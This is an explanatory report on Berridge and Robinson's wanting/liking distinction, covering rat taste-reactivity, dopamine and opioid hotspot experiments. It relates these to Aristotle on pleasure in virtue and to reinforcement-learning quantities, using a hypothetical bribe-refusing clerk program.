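# Wanting, liking and which learned signal would count as taking pleasure

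## The question and the ideas it rests on

Wanting and liking are two parts of a reward's appeal that everyday speech does not separate. Wanting is the pull that a reward, or a cue announcing it, exerts on attention and action. Liking is the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the late 1980s that different brain systems produce them, so an animal can work hard for something it barely enjoys, or enjoy something it would make no effort to get. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical scores, has exact terms for how a learner comes to pursue things. It is much less clear which of its quantities, if any, would count as enjoying them.

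A question in ethics, far older than either field, concerns the same gap. Suppose two officials each refuse a bribe. One refuses gladly, while the other refuses but then regrets the money all afternoon. An observer would see the same act in both cases. But Aristotle, in *Book 2* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, treats the pleasure or pain that comes with an action as the sign of a person's character.

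Aristotle calls a person temperate if they abstain from bodily pleasures and enjoy abstaining, and intemperate if they abstain but find it annoying. He asks a little less of the courageous person, who stands firm with delight or at least without pain. The bribe is not Aristotle's own example, but it looks more like a case of temperance than of courage, since the official gives up something attractive and faces nothing frightening. The mark of virtue would then be gladness, and mere absence of regret might fall short. Feeling nothing about money at all might not be enough either, because Aristotle objects to defining virtue as a state of being unaffected without adding when and how one should be unaffected.

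People come to abstain gladly through practice, or habituation. The *Nicomachean Ethics* compares virtue to bodily strength. Food and hard exertion make people strong, and strong people can then take more of both. Similarly, abstaining makes people temperate, and temperate people are the best at abstaining. People therefore have to abstain before they are temperate, and their early refusals may well hurt. Aristotle wants the training to start young because the feeling for pleasure is ingrained from infancy and hard to remove. He agrees with Plato that a good upbringing teaches children to enjoy and be pained by the right things. The comparison with strength explains why practice makes refusing easier, but it does not by itself explain why refusing should become pleasant.

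A program that learns from reward also gets its dispositions through repetition, which is why people are drawn to the comparison. What in such a program would correspond to the difference between the two officials?

### The quantities in a learning program

A simulated clerk in a permit office can illustrate the terms state, action, reward and policy. The state is the situation as the program registers it, such as an application on the desk with an envelope of cash underneath. An action is something the program can do in that state, such as keeping the envelope or handing it back. The reward is a number that the program receives after each action, for example +1 for a correctly issued permit. Neuroscientists also use "reward" for the food, drink or drug that an animal gets. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "hand envelopes back". Training pushes the policy toward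 the one that collects the most reward over time.

Later rewards usually count for less. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) defines the discount factor, γ, as a number from 0 to 1 that controls the importance of future rewards relative to immediate ones. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 3 counts as 2.7 if it is one step away and 2.43 if it is two steps away. The value estimate, V, is the learner's stored prediction of the total discounted reward to come from a state. A state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value if it reliably leads to states that do.

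The prediction error, δ, is the gap between what a step delivers or promises and what the learner had predicted:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the step, V(next) is the estimate for the state the program has just entered, and V(now) is the estimate for the state it has just left. If V(now) was 2, r is 1, and V(next) is 3, then δ is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7, which means the step went better than predicted. The learner then moves V(now) some fraction of the way toward the better estimate, here 3.7. With a fraction of one half, V(now) rises from 2 to 2.85. This method is called temporal-difference learning because the learner uses the difference between predictions at successive moments, without waiting for the final outcome.

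Many modern systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value and sends the prediction error, δ, to the actor. If δ is positive when the clerk returns an envelope, the actor becomes more likely to return the next one. The actor's learning rule thus favors actions that produce positive errors. The critic's rule uses the same errors to correct its value estimates, which shrinks later errors toward zero.

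Two made-up clerks show why the bribe is a hard case for this vocabulary. Clerk A's programmers give it +1 for handing an envelope back and 0 for everything else. Clerk B gets −1 for handing the envelope back and +1 for keeping it, but an audit on the next step gives it +3 for a clean record or −3 for a bribe. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, refusing has a value of −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 for clerk B, and keeping the money has a value of 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. Given enough trials, both clerks learn to refuse every time.

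Clerk B takes longer to get there. Its estimates all start at zero. On its first refusal δ is −1, which lowers the estimate for the envelope state to −0.5 and makes the actor less inclined to refuse again. Then the audit gives a reward of 3, and the estimate for the audit state rises to 1.5. If clerk B happens to refuse again, δ is −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.85, which makes the actor more inclined to refuse. The audit's reward now affects what the clerk learns at the moment of the bribe. After many rounds the estimates settle and the errors disappear.

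| At the moment of refusal | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Action | hands it back | hands it back |
| Reward | +1 | −1 |
| Value estimate just before, after learning | 1 | 1.7 |
| Value estimate just after, after learning | 0 | 3 |
| Prediction error, first attempt | +1 | −1 |
| Prediction error, after learning | 0 | 0 |

The two policies treat the envelope the same way, so anything that corresponds to gladness must be found in another quantity, and the other quantities compare the clerks differently. The reward differs sharply between them. The value estimate is positive for both, and higher for the clerk that is penalized for refusing. The prediction error differs on the first day but not once the clerks have learned. The −1 in the reward row is a number that a programmer typed in, and calling clerk A glad and clerk B regretful on the basis of that row assumes that reward is the quantity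 that corresponds to gladness, which is the point in question.

### Dopamine as the pleasure signal

Brains offer some outside evidence, because experimenters can change one chemical signal and see which part of an animal's response to reward changes with it. Certain nerve cells in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine across wide areas of the brain, including the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the forebrain that matters for motivation and for learning from reward. The brain also makes its own opioids, such as the endorphins, which act on the same receptors as morphine and heroin. A review of drug dependence, *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence* (2012), links the opioid system to consuming a reward, and to satiation and "bliss". The addiction review *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards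 a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* (2026) assigns wanting to dopamine and liking to opioids, as is now usual.

In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine also produced pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had argued for this view, and *Dopamine and Reward* (Wise, 2008) traces it back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for electrical stimulation of some parts of the brain. Olds soon wrote of "pleasure centers". Human patients also worked for such stimulation and found it pleasurable. Researchers first suspected a related chemical, noradrenaline, and turned to dopamine as drugs that blocked only one of the two became available.

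The hypothesis got its name from a 1978 experiment in which Wise's group trained rats to press a lever for food and then gave them pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. On the first day the rats pressed as much as they did without the drug, or nearly as much at the higher dose. On later test days they started normally but gave up earlier each time. Undrugged rats that stopped getting food showed a similar decline, with about 200 presses on the first day, then 100, 50 and 25. Another group had its first three pimozide injections in the home cage, without a lever, and got access to the lever only after the fourth. These rats pressed avidly, so a buildup of the drug could not explain the decline. The decline depended on having already eaten the food under pimozide, and Wise's group concluded that the food had been less enjoyable under the drug. George Fouriezos, a colleague, had already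 said "Pimozide takes the jolts out of the volts" about similar work with brain stimulation.

This is good evidence against the obvious alternative, that pimozide just made the rats clumsy or sluggish, but it is weaker evidence about pleasure. Wise's group counted lever presses, and the count would be the same whether a rat stopped because the pellet had become less pleasant or because the pellet, though just as pleasant, no longer motivated it to keep pressing. Inferring enjoyment from the presses requires assuming that pursuit and pleasure rise and fall together.

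Wise has since described the hypothesis more narrowly, as a claim about objectively measurable reward, with only a partial link to felt pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, quotes his earlier, stronger proposal that the brain turns dopamine signals into what "we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". When Wise formally set out the hypothesis in 1982, two thirds of the first commentaries contested it or offered an alternative, though mainly by arguing that the drugs impaired performance.

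Berridge says that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought wanting and liking were two aspects of the same thing, and that they began their dopamine experiments expecting to confirm Wise's hypothesis. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but reacted to sweetness as before, and Berridge recalls his "initial surprise and disappointment". The finding is somewhat more credible because the researchers had no stake in separating wanting from liking.

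Repeated drug use can leave the dopamine system over-reactive for months or years. The old view that dopamine is pleasure made this finding seem irrelevant to addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain that if the old view were right, people with an over-reactive dopamine system should enjoy each dose more and get by on less of the drug, but nobody thought addiction worked that way. They think most specialists have now stopped equating dopamine with pleasure, but they quote prominent addiction researchers, including in papers from 2016 and later, whose phrasing only makes sense if the two are the same.

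### Liking, wanting, desire and craving

Berridge puts quotation marks around "liking" and "wanting" to distinguish his technical terms from the ordinary words. This report uses both words in his technical sense, without the quotation marks. Liking is the hedonic reaction to a reward as it arrives, such as the response to sugar on the tongue. Berridge holds that this reaction can occur without any conscious feeling, so experimenters can study it in animals that cannot report feelings, but evidence of liking is not automatically evidence of felt pleasure.

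Wanting is incentive salience, a pull on attention and action that a person can feel without having decided anything. Desire has its everyday meaning, a thought-out wish for something. The two usually occur together, and wanting makes the desire more urgent, but either can occur without the other. A smoker who has resolved to quit but can't ignore the packet on the next table desires to stop but still wants the cigarette.

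Craving here means wanting something more strongly than the liking received, or the worth expected, would warrant. This is narrower than its usual sense in addiction research, where it often means a strong conscious feeling. Someone who keeps reaching into a bag of stale crisps shows a mild form of craving. Strong wanting alone is not craving, since a very thirsty person may want water intensely, enjoy it just as much, and be right about what it is worth.

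These words fit the regretful official fairly well, since he desires to stay honest and he wants the money. They are harder to apply to the glad official. Liking, as Berridge measures it, is a reaction to something received, but she receives nothing when she hands the envelope back, and her pleasure is in refusing it. Aristotle's account can include this pleasure, because he says in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that pleasure completes an activity. It is an open question whether his pleasure and Berridge's liking are the same kind of thing.

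## Liking, the pleasure reaction, and how it is measured

Liking is the pleasure reaction, which may or may not be felt. To measure it, an experimenter needs an outward sign that doesn't depend on the animal describing its state or working for the reward, because work would measure wanting. Berridge and Robinson (1998) point out in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that lever presses, the amount eaten and the choice between two foods all fail the second requirement. Facial reactions to sweet and bitter tastes meet both requirements, and human parents have always used them to tell what babies like.

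### The taste-reactivity test

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren developed the test in the mid-1970s to study rats with large parts of the brain removed or disconnected. Such rats no longer approach food, so they ran a tube into the front of the rat's mouth to deliver the taste directly, as Grill (2014) recalls in *Ingestive Classics*. They then filmed the mouth and went through the film frame by frame. Normal rats showed two quite stereotyped patterns, one to sugar and the other to quinine, which is very bitter.

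In Berridge and Robinson's version from the 1990s, the rat spends five minutes getting used to a transparent chamber. One milliliter of solution then flows into its mouth over one minute, while a video camera records its face in a mirror under the floor. A scorer plays the tape back at a tenth of normal speed or slower and counts movements. Rhythmic tongue protrusions straight ahead, tongue protrusions to the side, and paw licking count as liking. Gapes, chin rubs, face washing, flailing forelimbs and treading paws count as aversion. Some movements, such as rhythmic mouth movements or letting the solution drip out, don't reliably indicate either, and the scorer treats them as neutral.

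A gape lasts a moment, but a bout of tongue protrusions can last several seconds, so counting every movement would give long bouts too much weight. The scorer instead counts straight-ahead tongue protrusions in two-second bins and paw licks in five-second bins. A rat that protrudes its tongue for four seconds and then gapes twice gets 2 for liking and 2 for aversion. The scorer keeps the two scores separate because a rat can show less liking without showing more disgust.

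Scores for simple tastes follow the expected pattern. In *The Good and Bad Differentially Encoded within the Subthalamic Nucleus in Rats*, tongue protrusions increased as the sugar concentration rose from 4 to 10 to 32 percent. Quinine produced no tongue protrusions, and sugar produced no gapes at any strength.

Human newborns lick and make rhythmic tongue movements to sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones on the day they are born, before they could have learned to make these expressions for others. Apes and monkeys react in similar ways, though the resemblance to humans weakens in more distant relatives. Rats also make rhythmic tongue protrusions to sugar and gape at quinine, but other parts of their reaction differ from a primate's. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, call the reactions homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor. Shared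 ancestry makes it reasonable to compare the movements across species, but it does not establish that they express pleasure in a rat. That depends on what else makes the movements change.

### Rats that stopped eating

The first experiment behind Berridge's change of mind about dopamine used 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine cells. Berridge, Venier and Robinson injected it into rats' substantia nigra, a midbrain region where many of these cells sit (*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia*, 1989). The rats stopped eating, but their reactions to tastes were essentially unchanged. If dopamine produced pleasure, those reactions should have shifted from liking toward aversion, and if it simply helped sensations to trigger movement, the rats should have reacted less to every taste.

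The pleasure hypothesis could still be defended. The rats had lost on average 85 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region involved in movement as well as motivation, and some researchers thought the full effects of such damage appear only when the loss exceeds 90 or 95 percent. Nobody had measured how much dopamine was left in the nucleus accumbens, where the toxin had probably spared a good deal of it.

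So Berridge and Robinson tried again in 1998, aiming at a point where the dopamine fibers from both midbrain sources run close together. They infused 8 micrograms of the toxin in 4 microliters of fluid into both sides of the brain in 28 rats, and gave 10 control rats the fluid alone. They kept the damaged rats alive by tube feeding. Two died, and they excluded others that began to eat again, because they were testing whether liking survives when wanting is gone. That left 12 rats that ate nothing on their own throughout the first series of tests, which ended 17 days after surgery.

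| Rats that stopped eating | Dopamine lost, neostriatum | Dopamine lost, accumbens |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 90% | 74% |
| The 8 with the greatest neostriatal loss | 98.8% | 85% |
| The 3 with over 99% loss in both regions | 99.8% | 99% |

As a group, the 12 rats gave as many liking reactions to sugar as the controls did, and both groups gave more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The 12 rats also rejected quinine as firmly as the controls. The eight rats in the middle row scored higher than the controls for liking (5.9 against 3.3), but the three most depleted rats did not. Those three showed slightly more aversion to the weak sugar solution than the controls did (3.0 against 1.4), but no aversion to the strong one. If dopamine were pleasure, rats that would starve next to a full bowl should have shown a much larger change in these reactions.

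The psychologist Jane Stewart had suggested that the damage might have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, so that the brainstem still produced normal facial reactions while the forebrain enjoyed nothing. Berridge and Robinson tested this by giving eight of the damaged rats a new sweet drink, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Rats whose forebrain has been disconnected do not learn to gape at a taste after such pairings, but the dopamine-depleted rats did. After three pairings, their liking reactions had dropped and their aversive reactions had risen by about as much as in the controls. One of the three most depleted rats kept up its liking reactions, but all three showed more aversion.

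In a third experiment they injected diazepam (Valium), which increases liking reactions in normal rats, and it also increased them in the depleted rats. In the three most depleted rats the average score rose from about 4.7 to 14.3, although with so few animals the increase was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against Stewart's objection than the lithium result because, as Berridge and Robinson acknowledge, diazepam seems to act on taste within the brainstem, so it might increase liking reactions even if the forebrain were disconnected.

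The finding of no change is informative because the test can detect a change. Damage to a small site in the ventral pallidum, a region at the base of the forebrain that receives much of the accumbens's output, also stops rats eating, but those rats gape even at sugar. The test therefore separates two kinds of rat that could not be told apart by how much they ate.

Drug studies had similar results. Pimozide, which made Wise's rats stop pressing the lever, did not shift taste reactions toward aversion. Some studies by Parker and colleagues had suggested that it did so gradually if the taste continued for more than a few minutes, but the crucial result failed to replicate when the rival laboratories re-examined it together. The drugs do reduce the rat's ability to keep reacting vigorously for several minutes. Later drug trials in people are consistent with the rat results.

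Berridge and Robinson conclude from their rats only that liking a taste does not require normal dopamine in these two regions. Dopamine could still contribute in an ordinary brain, as one part of a system with backups. But it would be hard to keep calling it the pleasure signal when the reaction to sugar remains after 99 percent of it is gone.

### Hedonic hotspots

Removing dopamine leaves liking unchanged, but an opioid drug can increase it. To find where, Susana Peciña and Berridge injected tiny amounts of DAMGO, which activates mu opioid receptors, at many points in the medial shell, the part of the nucleus accumbens nearest the midline. At one site, toward the front and top, the drug doubled or tripled the number of liking reactions to sugar. Berridge and colleagues call such a site a hedonic hotspot. This one measures about a cubic millimeter, which is 30 percent of the medial shell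 and less than a tenth of the whole accumbens. NIDA's *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), a summary from the US drug-abuse institute, puts the increase at two to four times the number elsewhere in the medial shell, and reports that negative reactions to a bitter taste fell by 25 percent.

At most points in the medial shell outside the hotspot, DAMGO left liking unchanged, and in a "coldspot" further back it reduced liking. Yet the rats ate more wherever they received the drug. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that they ate two to eight times as much as normal, even when the drug was injected toward the back. A rat given DAMGO in the coldspot therefore eats more than usual while showing fewer signs of enjoying sweetness.

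This separates wanting from liking more cleanly than the dopamine experiments do, because the drug and the surrounding structure stay the same and only the injection site changes. It also conflicts with the usual shorthand of dopamine for wanting and opioids for liking, since opioids increase wanting across the entire medial shell but increase liking only in a small part of it.

Another hotspot occupies the back half of the ventral pallidum. DAMGO doubles liking there, but further forward it reduces both liking and eating. Researchers have found more hotspots in the orbitofrontal cortex behind the forehead, the insula (a fold of cortex deeper in), and the brainstem. The accumbens and pallidum hotspots seem to depend on each other, since blocking opioid receptors in one can cancel the increase in liking that DAMGO produces in the other. But stimulating the accumbens still increases eating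 when the pallidum hotspot is blocked.

The most recently reported hotspot is in the olfactory tubercle, which lies below the accumbens and receives signals about smell. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected rats with a drug and 25 minutes later gave them a 1 percent sugar solution, weak enough that liking reactions could still increase. In 13 rats given DAMGO in the inner front part of the tubercle, liking reactions rose to 173 percent of their level after an injection of plain fluid. In 12 rats given it in the outer front part, they fell to 61 percent. Two unrelated compounds, orexin and muscimol, nearly doubled liking reactions at the inner site and had no detectable effect at the outer one.

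A marker of cell activity suggested that DAMGO had affected cells only within about 0.3 millimeters of the injection, which supports the claim that the site matters. The evidence that the new hotspot recruits the older ones is weaker. Activity rose in the pallidum and orbitofrontal hotspots, but neither increase remained significant after Murata and Berridge corrected for testing 22 regions, and they detected no significant increase in the accumbens hotspot. They also tested only one dose of each drug.

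In this experiment, the rats made no liking movements between the injection and the arrival of the sugar. Judging by their facial reactions, the drug made a pleasant taste more pleasant but did not produce the liking reaction by itself. This fits the account in Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, where sweetness enters the brain as a mere sensation and the hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to it. On this account, liking is always a response to something, at least for tastes, and a hotspot strengthens that response rather than starting it.

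### Could the reactions be mere reflexes?

There is a serious case that they are. Grill and Norgren cut the connections between forebrain and hindbrain in rats. These rats never sought food, but they reacted just like intact rats when sugar or quinine reached their mouths. The hindbrain can evidently produce the whole display alone. Infants born without a forebrain also make faces at tastes.

In an intact rat, however, the response to the same taste changes with the rat's condition, which a fixed reflex would not do. Hunger increases liking reactions to sweetness, and a full stomach reduces them. A rat short of sodium starts to react to very salty water as it does to sugar, and goes back to disliking it when the shortage ends. If a rat gets sick after a sweet taste, it later gapes at that taste. People's ratings of how pleasant these tastes are change in the same directions under the same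 conditions. At least the learned change requires the forebrain, since rats without a connected forebrain keep their original reactions however often illness follows the taste.

Grill, working with Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin, also found that the learned change depends on what follows the taste. They gave rats a new sugary taste and followed it with lithium chloride, a shock to the feet, or a dose of lactose that upset the lower gut. All three groups then avoided the sugar about equally, but only the lithium group gaped when it entered their mouths. The others licked and swallowed it as before. Pelchat and Rozin had found the same difference in people. Those who had been nauseous after a food came to find it unpleasant, while those who had suffered cramps or gas ate less of it but still called it tasty. Measuring only avoidance would have missed this difference in both species.

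Wise argued instead that the test only measures whether a rat swallows or rejects food, and so adds little to measuring how much it eats. Against this, Berridge and Robinson describe rats with damage to the central amygdala, a forebrain region involved in emotion. When these rats ran short of sodium, they did not drink more salt water, or even swallow more of it when it flowed into their mouths. But their facial reactions still changed normally, showing more liking and less aversion. Similarly, full rats refuse to swallow more sugar but do not gape at it.

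A third suggestion is that the reactions depend only on how a taste is sensed, not on how pleasant it is. For example, a sweet drink that once made a rat ill might now taste bitter to it. This is hard to rule out in rats, but people with a learned aversion to a sweet food say that it tastes as sweet as ever and that they now find the sweetness unpleasant. Hunger likewise makes people rate sweet things as more pleasant but not sweeter. The suggestion is more plausible for salt, because a lack of sodium may well change how intense salt tastes.

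In recordings from single neurons in rats, cells in the pallidum hotspot normally fire more to sugar than to water three times as salty as the sea. When the experimenters depleted the rats of sodium, the salty water elicited as much liking as sugar, and the cells fired just as vigorously to it. A cell that only detected sweetness should not do this. A change in how intense the salt tasted also seems an unlikely explanation, since a stronger salt taste would not obviously make a disgusting solution delicious.

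### Liking and felt pleasure

The conditions that change how much pleasure people report also change taste reactions in rats, so if rats do feel pleasure in food, these reactions are probably a good guide to when they feel it. None of this shows that rats feel pleasure, and Berridge and Robinson say outright that the taste reactivity test does not measure subjective experience.

Berridge cites two kinds of experiment in people to support the view that liking can occur without any feeling. In one, cocaine users chose and worked for infusions too weak for them to notice any effect. In the other, experimenters flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at people too briefly for them to see consciously. Their mood ratings did not change, but thirsty participants shown happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than those shown neutral faces. Angry faces had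 the opposite effect.

These experiments are good evidence that something with a positive or negative direction can influence people without their noticing. They are weaker evidence of unfelt *liking*, because working for an infusion, pouring a drink and offering money for it all measure pursuit. Berridge himself describes the faces as changing how much the participants wanted the drink. Inferring liking from pursuit is the same step that made Wise's lever presses inconclusive.

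The taste reactions of rats and infants without a working forebrain come closer to showing unfelt liking, because experimenters observe the pleasure reaction itself and, in Berridge and Robinson's view, there is almost certainly no experience. But the reaction also looks most like a reflex in these cases. The evidence is strongest for unfelt wanting and unfelt facial reactions. It is plausible, but less well supported, that a full liking process, the kind that changes with hunger and learning, can run without any feeling.

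The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would not call such a process an emotion. He holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, that verbal report is the best evidence of one, and that the states of animals should count as unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Berridge replies that this is a double standard, since nobody can prove what another adult human feels either. The disagreement is partly about words, because a reader who follows LeDoux can accept every result above and still decline to call liking a pleasure.

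Berridge questions how far to trust what people say about their pleasures. He points out that people often misdescribe their own reactions, and that attending closely to a pleasure can make it fade. He adds that a computer program might talk convincingly about enjoying a sunset without enjoying anything. If he is right, a learning program's statement that it enjoys its work would not settle whether anything in it corresponds to liking, and researchers would have to examine what its internal signals do.

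## Wanting, the pull that a cue exerts

Work, choice and approach are the natural measures of wanting, or incentive salience, though they are poor measures of liking. Wanting usually peaks briefly when an animal meets a cue it has learned to connect with a reward, and people can also trigger a peak by vividly imagining the reward. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* gives three tests of whether a cue has incentive salience: the cue attracts the animal, the animal will work just to get the cue, and the cue makes the animal try harder for the reward itself.

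The strength of the pull depends on the state of the body as well as on the cue. The psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the motivating properties of the rewards they predict. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that hunger, thirst and similar states strengthen or weaken those properties. On this view, hunger motivates eating mainly by making food and its cues more attractive, and much less by being a discomfort the animal tries to end. Berridge points out that rats do not eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue for food they once ate while hungry can make them eat even when they are no longer hungry.

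### Desire, habit and expected pleasure

A man who has used heroin for fifteen years might truthfully tell his doctor that he has decided to quit and no longer expects any pleasure from the drug. If he passes the corner where he used to buy it on his way home, he may still take it again by evening. Robinson and Berridge suspect that a few addicted people get no significant pleasure from drugs they still want, though others enjoy them as much as ever.

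The man's desire was to stop. Desire draws on memories and on beliefs about what an action will lead to, while wanting responds to whatever cue is present. The psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with children show the difference. A child could have one marshmallow at once, or two after waiting a few minutes. Waiting was harder with a marshmallow in view, although seeing it did not make one marshmallow better than two. Children who managed to wait often turned away or thought of the marshmallow as a photograph.

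Wanting can also occur without any matching desire. Cocaine users worked for infusions too weak to notice. They insisted that they were pressing both buttons equally and that both gave a placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, though they did not work for an actual placebo.

Habit would explain the man's relapse if he had bought the heroin without thinking about what he was doing. In its oldest sense, a habit is an automatic response to a stimulus, and it tends to occur when a person is thinking about something else. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that the apple he had just finished was a splendid way of avoiding a smoke, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie may not have wanted that cigarette. Wanting, by contrast, seizes attention and can make people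 do things they have never done before, such as tracking down a new dealer.

The last of the three, expected pleasure, is the easiest to confuse with wanting because people usually want what they expect to enjoy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues separated several meanings of "utility". Predicted utility is how good someone expects an outcome to be, and decision utility is how strongly they pursue it when they choose. Berridge and Aldridge treat incentive salience as a kind of decision utility. The man with the heroin is a case of craving because the drug has high decision utility for him but low predicted utility.

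### Raising wanting with dopamine

Experiments are needed to show that wanting can rise by itself. In one from 2000, Berridge's laboratory taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. A second lever did nothing. In separate sessions, with the levers locked, a light came on for 30 seconds and three free pellets followed. Each rat had 50 of these pairings. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine signaling, into the shell of the nucleus accumbens. During the test, neither lever gave sugar, and the light came on every few minutes whatever the rat did.

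This arrangement rules out two other explanations. The drug could not have made the rats press more by making the sugar taste better, because there was no sugar. The light also could not have rewarded pressing, because pressing did not turn it on.

The light made rats press the sugar lever more even when they were injected with plain fluid instead of amphetamine. Amphetamine increased pressing during the light by up to 400 percent, but it had no reliable effect on pressing the sugar lever when the light was off. In another group the cue was a sound from a wall speaker, so the rats could not simply have been drawn to a lit-up lever. Amphetamine more than doubled their pressing during the sound.

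Pressing between cues, which Berridge takes to reflect what the rat expects a press to earn, stayed about the same under amphetamine. The peaks in pressing set off by the cue grew much larger and faded within a minute or so of the cue's disappearance. The drug was present throughout, so if it had made the rats expect more from sugar in general, they should have pressed harder all the time.

To check liking, the researchers gave the same doses to 11 other rats and let a mixture of sugar and quinine flow into their mouths. A bittersweet taste leaves room for liking to rise or fall. Liking did not rise at any dose, and if anything fell slightly. Morphine at a similar site does increase liking reactions, so this test would probably have detected an increase.

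Mice with excess dopamine show a similar pattern. In a 2003 experiment, 12 mice carried a mutation that left them with only a tenth of the normal amount of the protein that clears away released dopamine. This raised the dopamine outside their cells by 70 percent. They ate about a fifth more chow than 12 normal mice, and they learned faster to run down an alley for a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants hardly stopped on the way, but with pauses and detours left out, both groups ran at about the same speed.

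| Per trial in the alley | Mutant mice | Normal mice |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 1.3 | 15.2 |
| Reversals of direction | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The researchers then filmed the mice's faces as they drank sugar water at three strengths. The mutants showed no more liking than normal mice at the two weaker strengths, and slightly less at the strongest.

The mouse experiment is less convincing on its own than the rat experiment. The mutants might have run more directly because dopamine helped them learn the task, and a mutation present from birth can change much else in a brain. The rats had finished learning before they received any amphetamine, and each rat served as its own control. The two experiments raised dopamine in such different ways that they are unlikely to share the same flaw.

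### Rats drawn to a shock

The reward in those experiments was pleasant. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) tried to make rats want something painful. They used a virus to make cells in the central amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could switch them on through an optical fiber. A metal rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out from the cage wall and shocked any rat that touched it. The laser came on whenever a rat came within two centimeters of the rod.

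Control rats, whose virus did not make the cells respond to light, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many of them pushed bedding toward it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats kept returning to it. In daily 20-minute sessions, they took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two thirds of them also nibbled or chewed the rod, which shocked them in the mouth.

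When the experimenters hid the rod behind a block across the cage, all five stimulated rats that they tested climbed over it. Each time a rat touched the rod, the experimenters put the rat back on the other side, and it climbed over again, about five times in 15 minutes. In a different chamber, stimulated rats poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks, more than three times as often as they did for a sound from their home cage. The rod and its cue therefore both attracted the rats, which worked for each.

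The same laser stimulation did not attract the rats to a wooden block, or to a nearly identical rod with no current in it, which suggests that they were not coming back simply because the laser felt good. The stimulation seems to have magnified the importance of something that already mattered to the rat. When the experimenters instead paired it with foot shocks that the rats could not control, it made the rats more fearful of the cue.

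There is less evidence about liking here than in the taste experiments. Stimulated rats flinched from the rod just as control rats did. On a day without the laser, they almost stopped chewing the rod after the first shock and began to push bedding at it. The shocks evidently still hurt, but a flinch is close to a reflex and doesn't rule out some pleasure mixed in with the pain. Pleasure could explain the results only if it depended on the current being on, which would be strange. A simpler explanation is an extreme form of craving, in which the thing wanted has no apparent worth.

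A follow-up, *Wanting what hurts*, shows that stimulating only the central amygdala cells with D1 dopamine receptors is enough to produce the attraction.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* holds that wanting normally works by changing how much a reward is worth, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. The experiments with amphetamine, mutant mice and lasers all fit this description. They show that the brain can produce wanting without extra liking, but they are weak evidence of how often a healthy brain does so in ordinary life.

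### The salt experiment

Salt appetite is a more natural test, because wild animals often run short of sodium. Laboratory rats almost never do. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that this is useful because experimenters can put a rat into a bodily state it has never been in before. The rat cannot have learned what anything is worth in that state.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue's pull is just a record of past rewards. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who co-founded the theory of wanting.) They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. When the salt lever appeared with its own sound, a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as the sea, flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. Another lever and sound signaled sugar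 water, and a third lever signaled nothing. The rats did not have to press anything, and they could not avoid the salt.

The rats quickly learned to nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the opposite wall while it was extended. The salt itself made them gape. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave them two drugs that create a strong salt appetite overnight, a diuretic and a hormone that mimics the body's signal for sodium shortage.

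The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that signaled nothing, so the salt appetite had not made them more interested in levers in general.

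Later that day the experimenters let the salt flow again. It now produced 40 times as many liking reactions as on any previous day, and fewer than half as many aversive ones. But the good taste did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. After several days with free access to salt, the rats' sodium returned to normal and the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the very strong solution again.

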